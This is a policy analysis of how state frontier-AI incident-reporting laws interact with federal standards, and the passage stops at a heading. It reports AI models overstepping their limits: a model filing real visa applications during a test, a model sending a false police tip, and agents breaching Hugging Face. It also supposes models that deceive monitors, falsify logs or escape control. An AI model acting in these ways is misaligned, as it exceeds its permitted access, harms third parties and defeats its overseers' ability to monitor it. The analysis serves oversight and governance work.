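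In early October, Trump announced a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). An incident at Anthropic prompted its first "action", according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). During a test, one of the company's models was meant to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Anthropic told the government, and the task force then demanded that developers immediately report such incidents and repair any damage.

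At its first formal meeting a few days later, the task force asked Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to work out how companies should report breaches, hacks and other incidents. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the task force has a 120-day deadline, which would fall around February 2027. As of early December, Michael does not appear to have published a reporting process.

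The day after that meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued joint guidance on incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, the ninth of which is "Notify Government".

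The task force's demand for disclosure has little legal force. The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so a company would not break federal law merely by ignoring the demand. The company might still face retaliation, however. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that Michael threatened to use export controls and other executive powers against uncooperative companies.

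Cal OES and the New York office would have little basis for assessing the demand either. "Immediately" is stricter than 15 days or 72 hours, but an agency would also need to know which incidents count and when the duty begins. A general instruction to disclose "incidents" is too vague to compare with the state's four categories.

The task force has also urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. That might make companies more candid with the federal government, but California and New York could still penalize a company that failed to report to the state.

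### How the nearest candidates fare

Four federal instruments come closest to what the clauses require. The table shows whether each meets the statutory conditions. CIRCIA is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, a 2022 law that CISA will carry out through a detailed rule.

| | CIRCIA rule | October 2026 guidance | CAISI's agreements with developers | Great American AI Act draft |
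|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents covered | Serious cyber incidents and ransom payments | AI agents' significant uninstructed actions that compromise controls; near-misses | None; the agreements concern testing | Critical safety incidents, with no need for actual harm but without deception of the developer |
| Deadline | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours after a ransom payment | No binding deadline | None for incidents | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent risk of death or serious injury |
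| Recipient | CISA | NIST, the NSA and CISA | CAISI, for tests only | CAISI, plus state attorneys general who opt in |
| Purpose | Protecting critical infrastructure from cyber threats | Preventing and managing unauthorized actions by AI agents | Assessing capabilities that affect national security | Managing catastrophic risk from frontier models |
| Legal force | Binding once final and in effect | Voluntary | Voluntary | None unless Congress enacts it |
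| Is it an eligible kind of text? | Yes, once final | Yes | **No** | Yes, if enacted |
| Is its reporting standard equivalent or stricter? | **No** | **Probably not** | **No** | **California: probably not. New York: no** |
| Does it have the required purpose? | **Probably not** | Probably | Arguably | Yes |

CIRCIA is the only one of the four that Congress has already enacted, but its reporting duty will not begin until CISA's rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024, missed an October 2025 deadline to finish it and sent a final version to the White House on October 1, 2026. According to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026), the rule was still pending on November 10, and only federal civilian agencies had to report to CISA. The final text was not public when the law firm Wiley Rein reviewed the process in *Last Call for Public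 Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, so its scope could differ from the proposal's.

CIRCIA's 72-hour deadline, much like New York's, runs from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The rule would apply across 16 critical infrastructure sectors, according to Executive Gov, and some frontier developers may fall within one of them. But CIRCIA requires a report from the organization that experiences a cyber incident. If a model escaped its developer's control and disabled a hospital's network, the hospital might have to report to CISA while the developer did not. If a model deceived its developer without compromising any system or information, there might be no cyber incident to report.

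CISA's reporting form, revised in November, also focuses on attacks on computer systems. Filers indicate whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat. "Insider threat" is the closest category for a model that hides its actions from its developer, but it fits awkwardly. The rule also has no counterpart to the states' emergency disclosure for danger to life, since its only 24-hour deadline applies to ransom payments.

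The October guidance comes much closer. It defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set or the operator's ability to oversee it. An incident can qualify even if nobody outside the company is harmed. The guidance also defines near-misses as events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

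The guidance is in some ways broader than state law. Hoefer observes that the visa applications look like a control incident, but they were probably not a critical safety incident under California law, because nobody was hurt and using the wrong website is not by itself a deceptive technique against the developer. The guidance would also cover a loss of control that injured nobody. Neither state requires developers to report such an incident unless it involves deception that materially raises catastrophic risk.

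A control incident must involve an "uninstructed" action, meaning one that neither the operator nor an adversary directed. If a thief stole a model's weights and someone died as a result, the theft would be reportable in both states but would not be a control incident. A model that followed a terrorist's instructions and helped build a biological weapon would also fall outside the definition. These are among the most serious events the state laws cover, and reporting more near-misses would not make up for missing them.

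For that reason the guidance would probably fail the test whatever deadline a company used for notifying the government. NIST, NSA and CISA also tell companies to set their own criteria and severity scores for incidents, and list severity scoring as an area for future work. Two developers could therefore disagree about whether the same action was "significant" enough to report.

CAISI's agreements fail at an earlier stage. The agreements announced in May 2026 cover testing before deployment, according to Cryovault Solutions' *NIST backs frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Neither state act defines "guidance document", but a 2007 bulletin from the White House Office of Management and Budget used the term for agency statements of general applicability. A contract or memorandum with one company does not fit that description. Neither does the Accord on Super Intelligence, which is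 an agreement with particular developers.

Daws reports that the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, may let industry leaders form a self-regulatory body to set safety and security standards. Its standards would be private, so neither state could designate them unless a federal document adopted them.

### The Great American AI Act draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. It is the most useful candidate to examine because much of it follows the state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations for a frontier model and largely the same definition of catastrophic risk. The draft's purpose would therefore satisfy both equivalence clauses.

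The draft would require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to CAISI within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the same limits California sets. The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office words the first limit differently, as "within 15 days of a critical safety incident". If the period started with the incident, a company could miss the deadline before it knew about the incident. For example, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and the company did not detect it until late September. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the period as starting at discovery, which is more sensible and matches California's rule.

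The draft covers some incidents that New York does not, but its 15-day reporting deadline alone disqualifies it there. New York requires reports within 72 hours, and a report that arrives 12 days after that can't serve as an early warning.

California's decision would depend on the draft's definition of a critical safety incident, which differs from the state's in two ways. The draft does not require actual harm, so a developer would have to report some events that California leaves out, such as a theft of model weights that has not yet injured anyone. But it omits incidents, covered by California, in which a model uses deceptive techniques to evade its developer's controls or monitoring.

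That omission is serious because deception may well be the most common kind of reportable incident. Some cases might still count as a loss of control, since the draft would not require an injury, but others would not. If a model falsified its logs for a week while its developer could still shut it down at any moment, the developer might reasonably say that it never lost control. Cal OES could accept the draft only if it decided that the draft's wider coverage of other incidents made up for this gap, and a safety group would have a good argument that the law does not allow that.

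Federal officials might fix the problem later. The draft would let the Secretary of Commerce make rules to carry out its provisions, and CAISI's director would recommend updates to key definitions every year from 2028. But a rule that added a category of incident Congress had left out would likely face a lawsuit, so amending the draft would be much safer.

The draft would also cover fewer companies. A frontier developer would need more than $50 million in gross revenue, while the state laws set no minimum for this group. A research company could raise billions of dollars from investors and train a frontier model, yet owe no federal reports because it had no product to sell. This would not prevent designation, because the company would still have to report to the states. But if Congress also stopped the states from requiring reports, the company would not have to report to either level of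 government.

### A federal standard that leaves the clauses nothing to do

For three years, the draft would prohibit states from establishing, continuing in effect or enforcing any law that specifically regulates the development of AI models. A document from Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but Roll Call notes that the bill does not distinguish this from preemption.

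If Congress expanded the draft's reporting rules to cover deceptive models and shortened the deadline to 72 hours, the federal law would be a strong candidate for designation in both states. But if the same law's bar on state rules covered the states' reporting duties, developers would have no reason to file a declaration. The bar might even prohibit a new state regulation designating the federal law.

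The draft's bar on state laws might not cover every incident, because it would exempt laws on activities after deployment, including the distribution and use of AI systems. California could argue that a duty to report injuries caused by a publicly available model regulates the model's use. A developer would answer that the duty falls only on companies that train frontier models and applies even to models still in training. The developer has the better argument for incidents during training or testing. For incidents involving released models, the outcome is uncertain, so the equivalence clauses could still be useful. The statement from Trahan's office favors the developer, but a court would give more weight to the law's text.

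The effect would also be temporary. If the law took effect on July 1, 2027, the bar would expire on July 1, 2030. Preemption normally makes a state law unenforceable without repealing it, so the state duties should become enforceable again on that date unless Congress extended the bar or the legislatures had changed them. The sponsors' summary gives an expiry date for the bar but not for the federal reporting duty, so developers would then owe both federal and state reports, and designation would start to benefit them. The three years could also give the state agencies a record of how well the federal system worked.

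If the bar applied to the state duties, the research company with no product would not have to report to anyone during those years, because it would be too small for the federal law to cover and neither state could enforce its own law.

### Newer bills that leave state law in place

By December, congressional proposals had moved away from the June draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which would preempt stronger state laws.

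- The revised FRONTIER Act, from Trahan, is the least prescriptive and would not set binding federal safety standards. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, identifies the version before Congress in July as H.R. 9925.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require federal approval before a company could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

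A federal law that created a reporting duty but left the states' duties in force would suit the equivalence clauses better than the June draft, because developers would face duplicate reports and the states could let them comply by meeting the federal duty. Whether the law qualified would still depend on the incidents it covered, its deadline and its purpose. A federal duty to report dangerous capabilities, like the one described in PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), would not be enough by itself. Finding in a test that a model could help design a pathogen is different from learning that it has helped someone release one.

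None of these bills is likely to help developers soon. Any that Congress has not passed when its two-year term ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse and must be reintroduced. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, so if it became law in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028. The states would still have to complete their own rulemaking before developers could use any reporting standard in the act.

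### Why the clauses accept guidance documents

The clauses do not depend on Congress, because a state can also designate a federal guidance document. To impose a binding duty, a federal agency needs authority from Congress and must usually go through a long rulemaking. Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022, for example, and more than four years later companies still had no duty to report under it. By contrast, NIST, the NSA and CISA published their October guidance within days of the White House's demand for disclosure.

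NIST cannot punish companies that ignore its voluntary guidance, but it would not need that power here, because state law holds a developer to designated guidance once the developer chooses to follow it. The federal agency provides a common text and receives the reports, and the state attorney general can seek penalties.

A suitable document could be short. It would need to cover the states' four kinds of incident, call for reports within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that one had occurred, and include the 24-hour disclosure for emergencies. It would also have to make clear that the reports are meant to help assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. Such a document could qualify in both states and still keep the October document's wider treatment of control incidents and near-misses. NIST has already invited developers and incident responders to a workshop on AI incident management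 that will inform future guidelines.

If NIST published that guide on February 1, 2027 and both state agencies proposed designations within a month, New York could probably finalize its designation by early summer and California by October 1. That would be almost a year before most of the SAFE AI Act's provisions could take effect, even if Congress passed it in March.

However, federal officials can withdraw guidance much more easily than Congress can repeal a law, and nothing obliges them to keep staff available to read the reports. A state agency might reasonably refuse to stop receiving reports directly in exchange for a voluntary program that the next administration could close.

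Michael's reporting process could also become a candidate for designation. If his office published general instructions that defined incidents and set deadlines, Cal OES and the New York office could compare them with state law. If companies received only private instructions or a classified procedure, the states would have no public text to designate, and developers would keep reporting to each state separately.

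## What information and enforcement power the states keep

A developer that switches to a designated federal standard must send New York copies of its incident reports but doesn't have to send California anything. In both states, a breach of the federal standard still violates the state act, but neither act's penalty provision mentions such a breach. California also might never learn that a breach occurred.

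### One report in two states

Suppose both states have designated a federal rule that requires a report to a federal agency within 72 hours but has no shorter deadline for emergencies. A developer has declared in both states that it will follow the rule. At 9 a.m. on Monday, November 8, 2027, it learns that one of its models has escaped its control and tampered with equipment at a chemical plant, injuring a worker. It reports to the federal agency at noon on Wednesday.

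| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| What the state agency receives on Wednesday | Nothing | A copy of the federal report |
| Review | Cal OES has no report to review | The New York office must review the copy |
| Passing the report on | Cal OES has nothing to pass on | The office may send it to other government bodies and must consider sending it to the attorney general |
| Annual report due January 1, 2028 | Leaves out the incident unless Cal OES learns of it some other way | Counts the incident, without naming the developer |

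The New York State Senate's text requires the office to review reports "submitted by frontier developers." It does not mention copies separately, but a copy that a developer must send under the same section should count as a submitted report.

### What Cal OES would miss

In the text CounselStack reproduces, California's annual report covers incidents that Cal OES has "reviewed" since the previous report. This wording doesn't limit the report to incidents that developers submitted, so Cal OES could also review and include an incident it learned about from a federal agency or a member of the public.

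California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first annual report as due on January 1, 2027. The equivalence clause cannot affect that report because Cal OES has not designated any federal standard, but it could leave gaps in the report due a year later.

Critical safety incidents should be rare, so one or two missing reports could substantially change the annual count. If an annual report recorded no incidents, lawmakers could not tell whether none had happened or whether developers had reported them all to the federal government. Cal OES could reduce the confusion by also stating how many developers had filed declarations of intent.

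This loss matters because SB 53 is partly a way of gathering evidence. Ziosi and colleagues describe its aim as producing more evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. The legislature would have less of that evidence when deciding whether to strengthen the law.

Lawmakers wrote in the act's findings that timely reporting "to the government" is essential, but they did not specify which government. A prompt federal report therefore serves part of the act's purpose. It may work well if a foreign state has stolen a model, since federal agencies would lead the response, but it is less useful for an incident at a chemical plant in Fresno, where local responders would arrive first.

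California may not receive many reports even from developers that report directly. When OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The research organization GovAI notes in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that OpenAI did notify EU authorities. The equivalence clause would not have reduced the information Cal OES received about that breach.

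California would lose more by not receiving incident reports if it adopted the recommendations its Governor announced in November. They would widen incident reporting and let the state order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. State officials could hardly use that power if the developer had reported the emergency only to a federal agency.

Cal OES could try to prevent the problem by refusing to designate a federal standard until the federal agency agreed to share its reports. A developer might object that SB 53 allows a standard to qualify without requiring reports to the state. But Cal OES has discretion over whether to designate a standard that qualifies.

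Ordering developers to send copies would be riskier because SB 53 gives Cal OES no express power to add conditions to the federal route, and a developer that meets the federal standard is deemed compliant without sending anything. The legislature could fix this by adding New York's requirement to SB 53.

### What New York's copies contain

New York's requirement covers "any critical safety incident reports required by such federal standards". The office therefore receives the information that federal officials require, which may be more or less than its own form would require. If federal officials did not ask whether an incident arose from internal use of a model, the copy might not mention it. If they required a follow-up report on causes, New York should receive that too, although its own law makes amended reports optional.

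A developer doesn't have to send New York copies of reports it makes voluntarily to the federal government. For example, if the designated standard covered only incidents that caused harm, a developer that also reported a near-miss to the federal agency would not have to tell the New York office about it.

The office might also miss some reports that the federal standard does require. The RAISE Act's definition of "critical safety incident" excludes a theft of model weights that has hurt nobody. If the federal standard required a report of such a theft, a developer could argue that the report was not a "critical safety incident report", so the developer did not have to send New York a copy. The office could answer that the phrase covers any incident report the designated standard requires. That reading is more useful, but the Act's definition favors the developer.

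The copy requirement probably covers reports called for in guidance documents, although a developer might say that voluntary guidance does not "require" any report. New York lets developers comply by meeting the standards stated in guidance, and the copy requirement would be pointless for guidance if none of those reports counted.

The office can address some of these gaps through its rulemaking power. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026), the office may consider further reporting requirements, including plans for sharing information. A rule requiring details of what happened after an incident would be fairly safe from challenge, because the statute mentions such information. A rule that restored the direct report would be easier to challenge, because the statute treats a developer on the federal route as having met that duty.

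### Whether the public could request the copies

New York exempts from its Freedom of Information Law any critical safety incident report submitted to the office "pursuant to this section". The requirement to send New York a copy of a federal report is in the same section, so the exemption should cover the copies. Someone requesting them could argue that a developer submits the report to the federal government and only "sends" New York a copy. New York courts read such exemptions narrowly, but this argument would probably fail because the distinction is too fine.

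A copy about a near-miss or a theft of model weights that causes no harm is less protected from disclosure. If the event is not a critical safety incident under New York's definition, the special exemption may not apply, and the office would have to rely on general exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets. This would give a developer a reason not to send such a copy if it was unsure whether it had to.

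The exemption also covers reports that the office passes to another government body, but only against requests under New York's law. It does not protect the original held by the federal government, which is subject to the federal Freedom of Information Act.

California's SB 53 exempts reports submitted to Cal OES under its reporting section from public disclosure, but that exemption might not cover a report that a federal agency chose to share. Cal OES could still argue under the general public-records law that the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighed the interest in disclosure. The legislature's findings in SB 53 would support that argument, because they say that releasing incident reports could threaten public safety or compromise a response. Even so, a federal agency might want firmer protection before sharing anything sensitive.

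### The 24-hour duty

In both states, deemed compliance also covers the 24-hour rule for imminent dangers. If the model at the chemical plant also had access to a second plant, the 24-hour rule might require the developer to warn someone by 9 a.m. on Tuesday, while the federal rule in the example would give the developer until Thursday.

The equivalence test should prevent an agency from accepting a federal text that lacks an emergency rule, unless the agency judges the text as a whole and accepts a strict deadline for ordinary incidents as a substitute. An agency might also leave the states' emergency rule out of the comparison because the states require developers to "disclose" an emergency but to "report" an ordinary incident. That would be a mistake, because deemed compliance would still cover the emergency rule.

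If an agency designated such a text anyway, the result would depend on how "to the extent" is read. Under the broader reading, the developer would have complied by reporting on Wednesday. The narrower reading preserves state requirements that have no federal counterpart, so the developer would have broken state law by not warning anyone on Tuesday.

The narrower reading has more support in California than in New York. California's act, in the text AGORA reproduces, "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", and one of those purposes is to inform authorities promptly of risks to public safety. New York's amendment has no such instruction. Its drafters also changed California's "this section" to "subdivision three", which contains the emergency rule. They could have named only the paragraph on ordinary reports, so a developer could argue that they meant to include the emergency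 rule as well as ordinary reports.

A federal standard with a 24-hour deadline could still send the warning to the wrong people. A message to a federal testing office would meet the deadline without helping the second plant. Under both clauses, a federal standard can qualify without requiring reports to the state, but neither clause mentions local police or fire departments. A state agency could reasonably insist that emergency warnings reach someone able to act on them.

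A good federal standard could also get information to New York's office sooner than the state's own rule does. The office would immediately receive a copy of any 24-hour federal report, while under the state rule the developer could alert the police instead, and the office would have to wait for the ordinary report.

The state rule also applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bioweapon example might not fit any of the four categories of incident if nobody had yet been harmed. A federal standard that covered imminent dangers before they caused harm would cover such cases.

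### Incidents that the federal standard leaves out

The words "to the extent" matter even more if a state designates a federal standard that omits a whole category of incident, such as a model deceiving its developer. A developer can meet a federal deadline instead of the state's, but it has no federal requirement to meet for an omitted incident, so it is harder to see how it could comply by following the federal standard. This is the strongest argument for the narrower reading, under which the developer would still have to report the deception to the state.

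The developer would reply that it had met every requirement of the designated standard. A court might hesitate to penalize the developer for relying on the state's own designation, especially if the agency had not warned developers about the omission.

An agency could try to avoid this by stating in its regulation that the federal route does not cover deceptive models. But neither clause expressly allows a partial designation, and a federal text that omits a category probably fails the equivalence test altogether. Refusing to designate that text would be safer.

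A federal standard may also cover more than state law. If it required developers to report every theft of model weights, a developer that had chosen the federal route would violate SB 53 by failing to report a theft, even one that hurt nobody. California could then enforce a broader reporting duty, though Cal OES would receive less information.

### Penalties for breaking the federal standard

The penalty provisions are separate from the equivalence clauses. They appear in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026). Both allow penalties when a large frontier developer does one of the following:

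- fails to publish or transmit a compliant document that the act requires;
- makes a prohibited false or misleading statement;
- fails to report an incident as required by the act's reporting section;
- fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework.

Neither list includes breaching a designated federal standard, so an attorney general would usually rely on the failure to report an incident. Because the equivalence clause is part of the reporting section, a developer that never reported the chemical plant incident to anyone would have failed to report it "as required by" that section.

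A late report leaves more room for argument in California. If the developer reported to the federal agency on the fifth day, it could argue that it did report the incident and that California normally allows 15 days. The attorney general has the better argument, because "as required" should include the federal deadline the developer chose. In New York, the report would also have missed the state's own 72-hour limit.

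Other breaches don't fit the lists well. If the federal standard required developers to keep a model's logs for a year after an incident, a developer that deleted them within the year would violate the state act on a literal reading, but would not have failed to report an incident. But a large developer that did not send New York its copy would probably have failed to "transmit" a required document.

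California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A large developer that files one federal report late could therefore owe the two states up to $2 million for a first violation, in addition to any federal penalty.

A smaller frontier developer faces no penalty under either section, even if it chose the federal route and then ignored it. The states might still be able to act under general business laws. California's Unfair Competition Law lets the attorney general seek an injunction against unlawful business practices and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. New York's attorney general can sue to stop repeated or persistent illegality in business. A court would have to decide whether those laws apply to such a violation, but both AI acts preserve existing remedies.

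The states can also penalize a large developer for violating its own safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the equivalence clauses do not excuse the developer from following it. If a developer committed in its framework to filing a federal report within 72 hours, a late report would also breach the framework, and both laws' penalty provisions cover such a breach.

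### How a state would find a breach

A state can punish a company for failing to report an incident only if it learns that the incident happened, which is already difficult. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that the enforcement of companies' safety commitments under SB 53 would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. GovAI found that the public had learned of recent incidents only through independent research and through disclosures by AI companies, breached companies and government evaluators.

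The federal route would make violations harder to detect in California. At present, if a newspaper describes a serious incident and Cal OES has no report of it after 15 days, the missing report suggests a violation. If the developer uses the federal route, a missing report would no longer suggest one, because the developer may have properly reported the incident to the federal government. In New York, a missing copy of the federal report would still be a warning sign.

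Proving a violation should be easier than detecting one. A state court generally cannot force a federal agency to hand over its files, but the attorney general could demand the developer's own copy of the report and check when it was sent. If the developer relied on deemed compliance as a defense, it would probably have to prove that it had met the federal standard. The harder question would be when the developer first had enough evidence to trigger the federal deadline, but that question could also arise with a report made directly to the state.

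### Other ways to learn of an incident

Federal officials could share reports with the states, but the state acts cannot require them to. Hoefer describes the White House task force's planned process as a way for developers to flag incidents to federal officials, with no role for the states. Under the June draft of the Great American AI Act, by contrast, state attorneys general could opt in to receive reports. California's attorney general could then pass them to Cal OES, because SB 53 lets the attorney general send incident reports to appropriate state agencies.

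If a developer is covered by both acts, New York could also give California its copy of a report that the federal agency refused to share. New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities", which is broad enough to include Cal OES. California has less freedom to share its reports with New York. SB 53 names the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies" as recipients, and the last phrase probably means California's own agencies.

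Whistleblowers are the other main source of information, and the equivalence clause broadens their protection in California. SB 53 protects employees who work on critical-incident risks if they reasonably believe that their company has violated the act and tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. Because breaching a designated federal standard violates the act, these employees are also protected if they report that the company missed a federal deadline, even one in a voluntary guide.

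An employee who sues over retaliation needs to show only that the disclosure probably contributed to it. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing without the disclosure. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting process and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Starting in January 2027, the attorney general will publish separate yearly figures on whistleblower reports, which might include some incidents missing from Cal OES's report.

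Lawmakers removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections before passing the bill, although contractors may do some of the testing and monitoring that reveals incidents. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, so an employee in New York would have to rely on the state's general labor law.

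## Whether the clauses bring the state laws closer together

An equivalence clause can spare a company duplicate incident reports, but it does not change the state duty it applies to. Even if both states designated the same federal rule, their own deadlines would still differ. The clause would not reduce a company's work in a year without a critical safety incident.

### The duties outside the clauses

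The clauses apply only to incident reporting, so a large frontier developer would still need a safety framework and transparency reports under both laws, and would have to pay New York's fees and file its ownership disclosure statement. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that developers must renew this statement every two years.

Neither clause covers the summaries of internal-use risk assessments either. California's reporting section mentions them only to require Cal OES to set up a confidential way to receive them. A company on the normal quarterly schedule must therefore send each state four summaries a year, however it reports incidents.

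Much of the case that the two laws remain fragmented rests on filings like these. In *New York's AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation*, written for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Omaar (2026) argued that nearly identical laws produce "a death by a thousand cuts" through duplicate filings and slightly different requirements. The clauses do little to address this complaint, because most of the filings recur every year, while critical safety incidents should be rare.

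Still, the remaining differences may cost companies less than they appear to. When two states require nearly the same safety framework, a company can write one document that satisfies both. Latham & Watkins advised companies already complying with the California and New York laws that a third law, in Illinois, would require no "significant new outlay of resources" for more than a year. That saving comes from the statutes' similar wording, not from the equivalence clauses.

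### A ten-day federal rule

Even for incident reports, a federal rule can qualify in one state and fail in the other. Suppose a federal rule copies the states' four kinds of incident and their 24-hour emergency disclosure, but requires other reports within ten days of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Cal OES could designate the rule because ten days is stricter than California's 15-day limit, but the New York office could not because ten days is longer than New York's 72-hour limit.

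Suppose Cal OES has designated the rule and a developer has declared its intent in California. At 9 a.m. on Monday, May 1, 2028, the developer has enough evidence that a model deceived its monitors in a reportable way, and there is no imminent danger to life.

| Recipient | Deadline without California's designation | Deadline with it |
|---|---|---|
| The New York office | May 4, 9 a.m. | May 4, 9 a.m. |
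| The federal agency | May 11 | May 11 |
| Cal OES | May 16 | No report owed |

By declaring, the developer avoids only the California report, which is due last and which it could have based on the one it sent New York twelve days earlier. Declaring also makes the federal deadline of May 11 enforceable under California law, and that deadline is five days earlier than California's own. Many companies might reasonably decide not to declare.

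New York would not have to reconsider a federal rule just because California had accepted it. Each agency designates for its own state, and neither clause gives weight to the other agency's decision or requires the two to consult. The agencies could still compare drafts and propose designating the same federal text at about the same time. But they could agree only on a text that met the stricter state's test on every point, and New York's is currently the stricter test on deadlines.

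### Illinois's wider clause

Illinois tried to give federal compliance much more legal effect. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", the Daily Herald reported. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its requirements to publish a safety framework and undergo yearly audits begin a year later.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enrolled text of SB 315, uses the same four kinds of critical safety incident as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough facts to reasonably believe it has occurred. The report goes to both the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the act.

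Section 17, titled "Interoperability", contains the equivalence clause. The agency, in consultation with the attorney general, "shall designate on its website" a process for declarations and one or more federal laws, regulations or guidance documents. A federal text must meet all of these conditions:

- its standards for reporting critical safety incidents are substantially equivalent to the act's or stricter, though it need not require reports to Illinois;
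- it is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk "in ways that are substantially equivalent to this Act";
- it requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits of their catastrophic-risk assessments and incident reporting, with requirements substantially equivalent to the act's or stricter.

As in the other states, a developer declares its intent, can later revoke it, and violates state law if it fails to meet the designated standard. The main differences are these:

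| Question | California and New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Must the agency designate a text that qualifies? | No | Yes |
| How does it designate? | By regulation | On its website |
| Must the federal text require audits? | No | Yes |
| What can federal compliance satisfy? | Incident reporting | The whole act, "to the extent" that the developer meets the federal standard |
| Must the developer send the state copies of federal incident reports? | New York only | No |
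| What if the text stops qualifying? | The agency must revoke the designation | The agency must issue updated guidance on its website |

Under the Illinois approach, the agency must designate a qualifying federal standard even if it prefers its own system, and a company could ask a court to enforce that duty. A judge might still defer to the agency on whether two standards were substantially equivalent, but the agency would need a reason for refusing based on the statutory conditions. Illinois might also act much faster than California, because posting a designation on a website could take days, while California's rulemaking takes months. However, an opponent could argue that Illinois's general rulemaking law still applies, since a designation changes how companies may comply.

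If Congress passed a law on safety frameworks, audits and incident reports, the wider coverage would allow Illinois to accept it in place of most of SB 315 without a new statute.

The Illinois clause is harder to use for incident reporting alone because a federal regime must meet all of its conditions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) both note that a federal regime without independent audits cannot qualify. A federal rule that required reports within 24 hours and covered every incident on the state's list, but did not require audits, would not qualify in Illinois. It could still qualify in California and New York.

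Suppose a federal reporting rule matches New York's in every respect but doesn't require audits, and both California and New York have designated it. A developer covered by the California, New York and Illinois laws would send a federal report, a copy of it to New York and two reports in Illinois. Without any designations, it would send five reports, one to the federal agency and one to each of the four state recipients. The two designations would therefore save it one report and let it reuse another. If the federal rule also required suitable audits and Illinois designated it too, the developer would need only the federal report and the New York copy.

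The audit condition also applies to developers that do not owe Illinois an audit. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue owes none, but it cannot use a federal reporting rule in Illinois unless that rule requires audits of larger companies. The clause makes no exception for 2027, when no developer yet owes Illinois an audit.

Even a federal law that copied the Illinois audit exactly might not qualify, because the federal audit must cover "critical safety incident reporting". The Illinois audit covers compliance with section 10, which contains the framework and transparency duties, but the duty to report incidents is in section 15. A copy would therefore cover incident reporting only indirectly, through the part of the framework on responding to incidents. The agency could treat this as a drafting error and accept the copy, because the clause asks for audit requirements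 substantially equivalent to the act's own. A company that wanted certainty would still prefer a federal law that explicitly mentioned incident reporting.

The greater danger for Illinois is that deemed compliance could replace too much. The act also protects whistleblowers, charges fees and requires a yearly disclosure statement, none of which a federal standard has to include. If "to the extent" is read broadly, a developer that met the whole federal standard would be deemed to comply with the whole act and could ignore those duties. Morrison Foerster reads the clause as covering only the "corresponding requirements" of the act. That reading is better, because lawmakers probably did not mean a federal rule on audits and incidents to cancel an employee's protection from retaliation. But that phrase is the law firm's, and the legislature could have avoided the doubt by listing the sections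 that a federal standard may replace.

Illinois could also lose more information than California. Without a rule requiring copies, a developer on the federal route might stop sending the state its incident reports, internal-use summaries and redacted audit reports. Since the agency only has to update its website when a federal text stops qualifying, companies could lose the federal route with little warning. A quick change is useful if a federal agency has just weakened its rule, but the act doesn't say when developers must resume reporting directly.

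### How California's AB 1 would change the comparison

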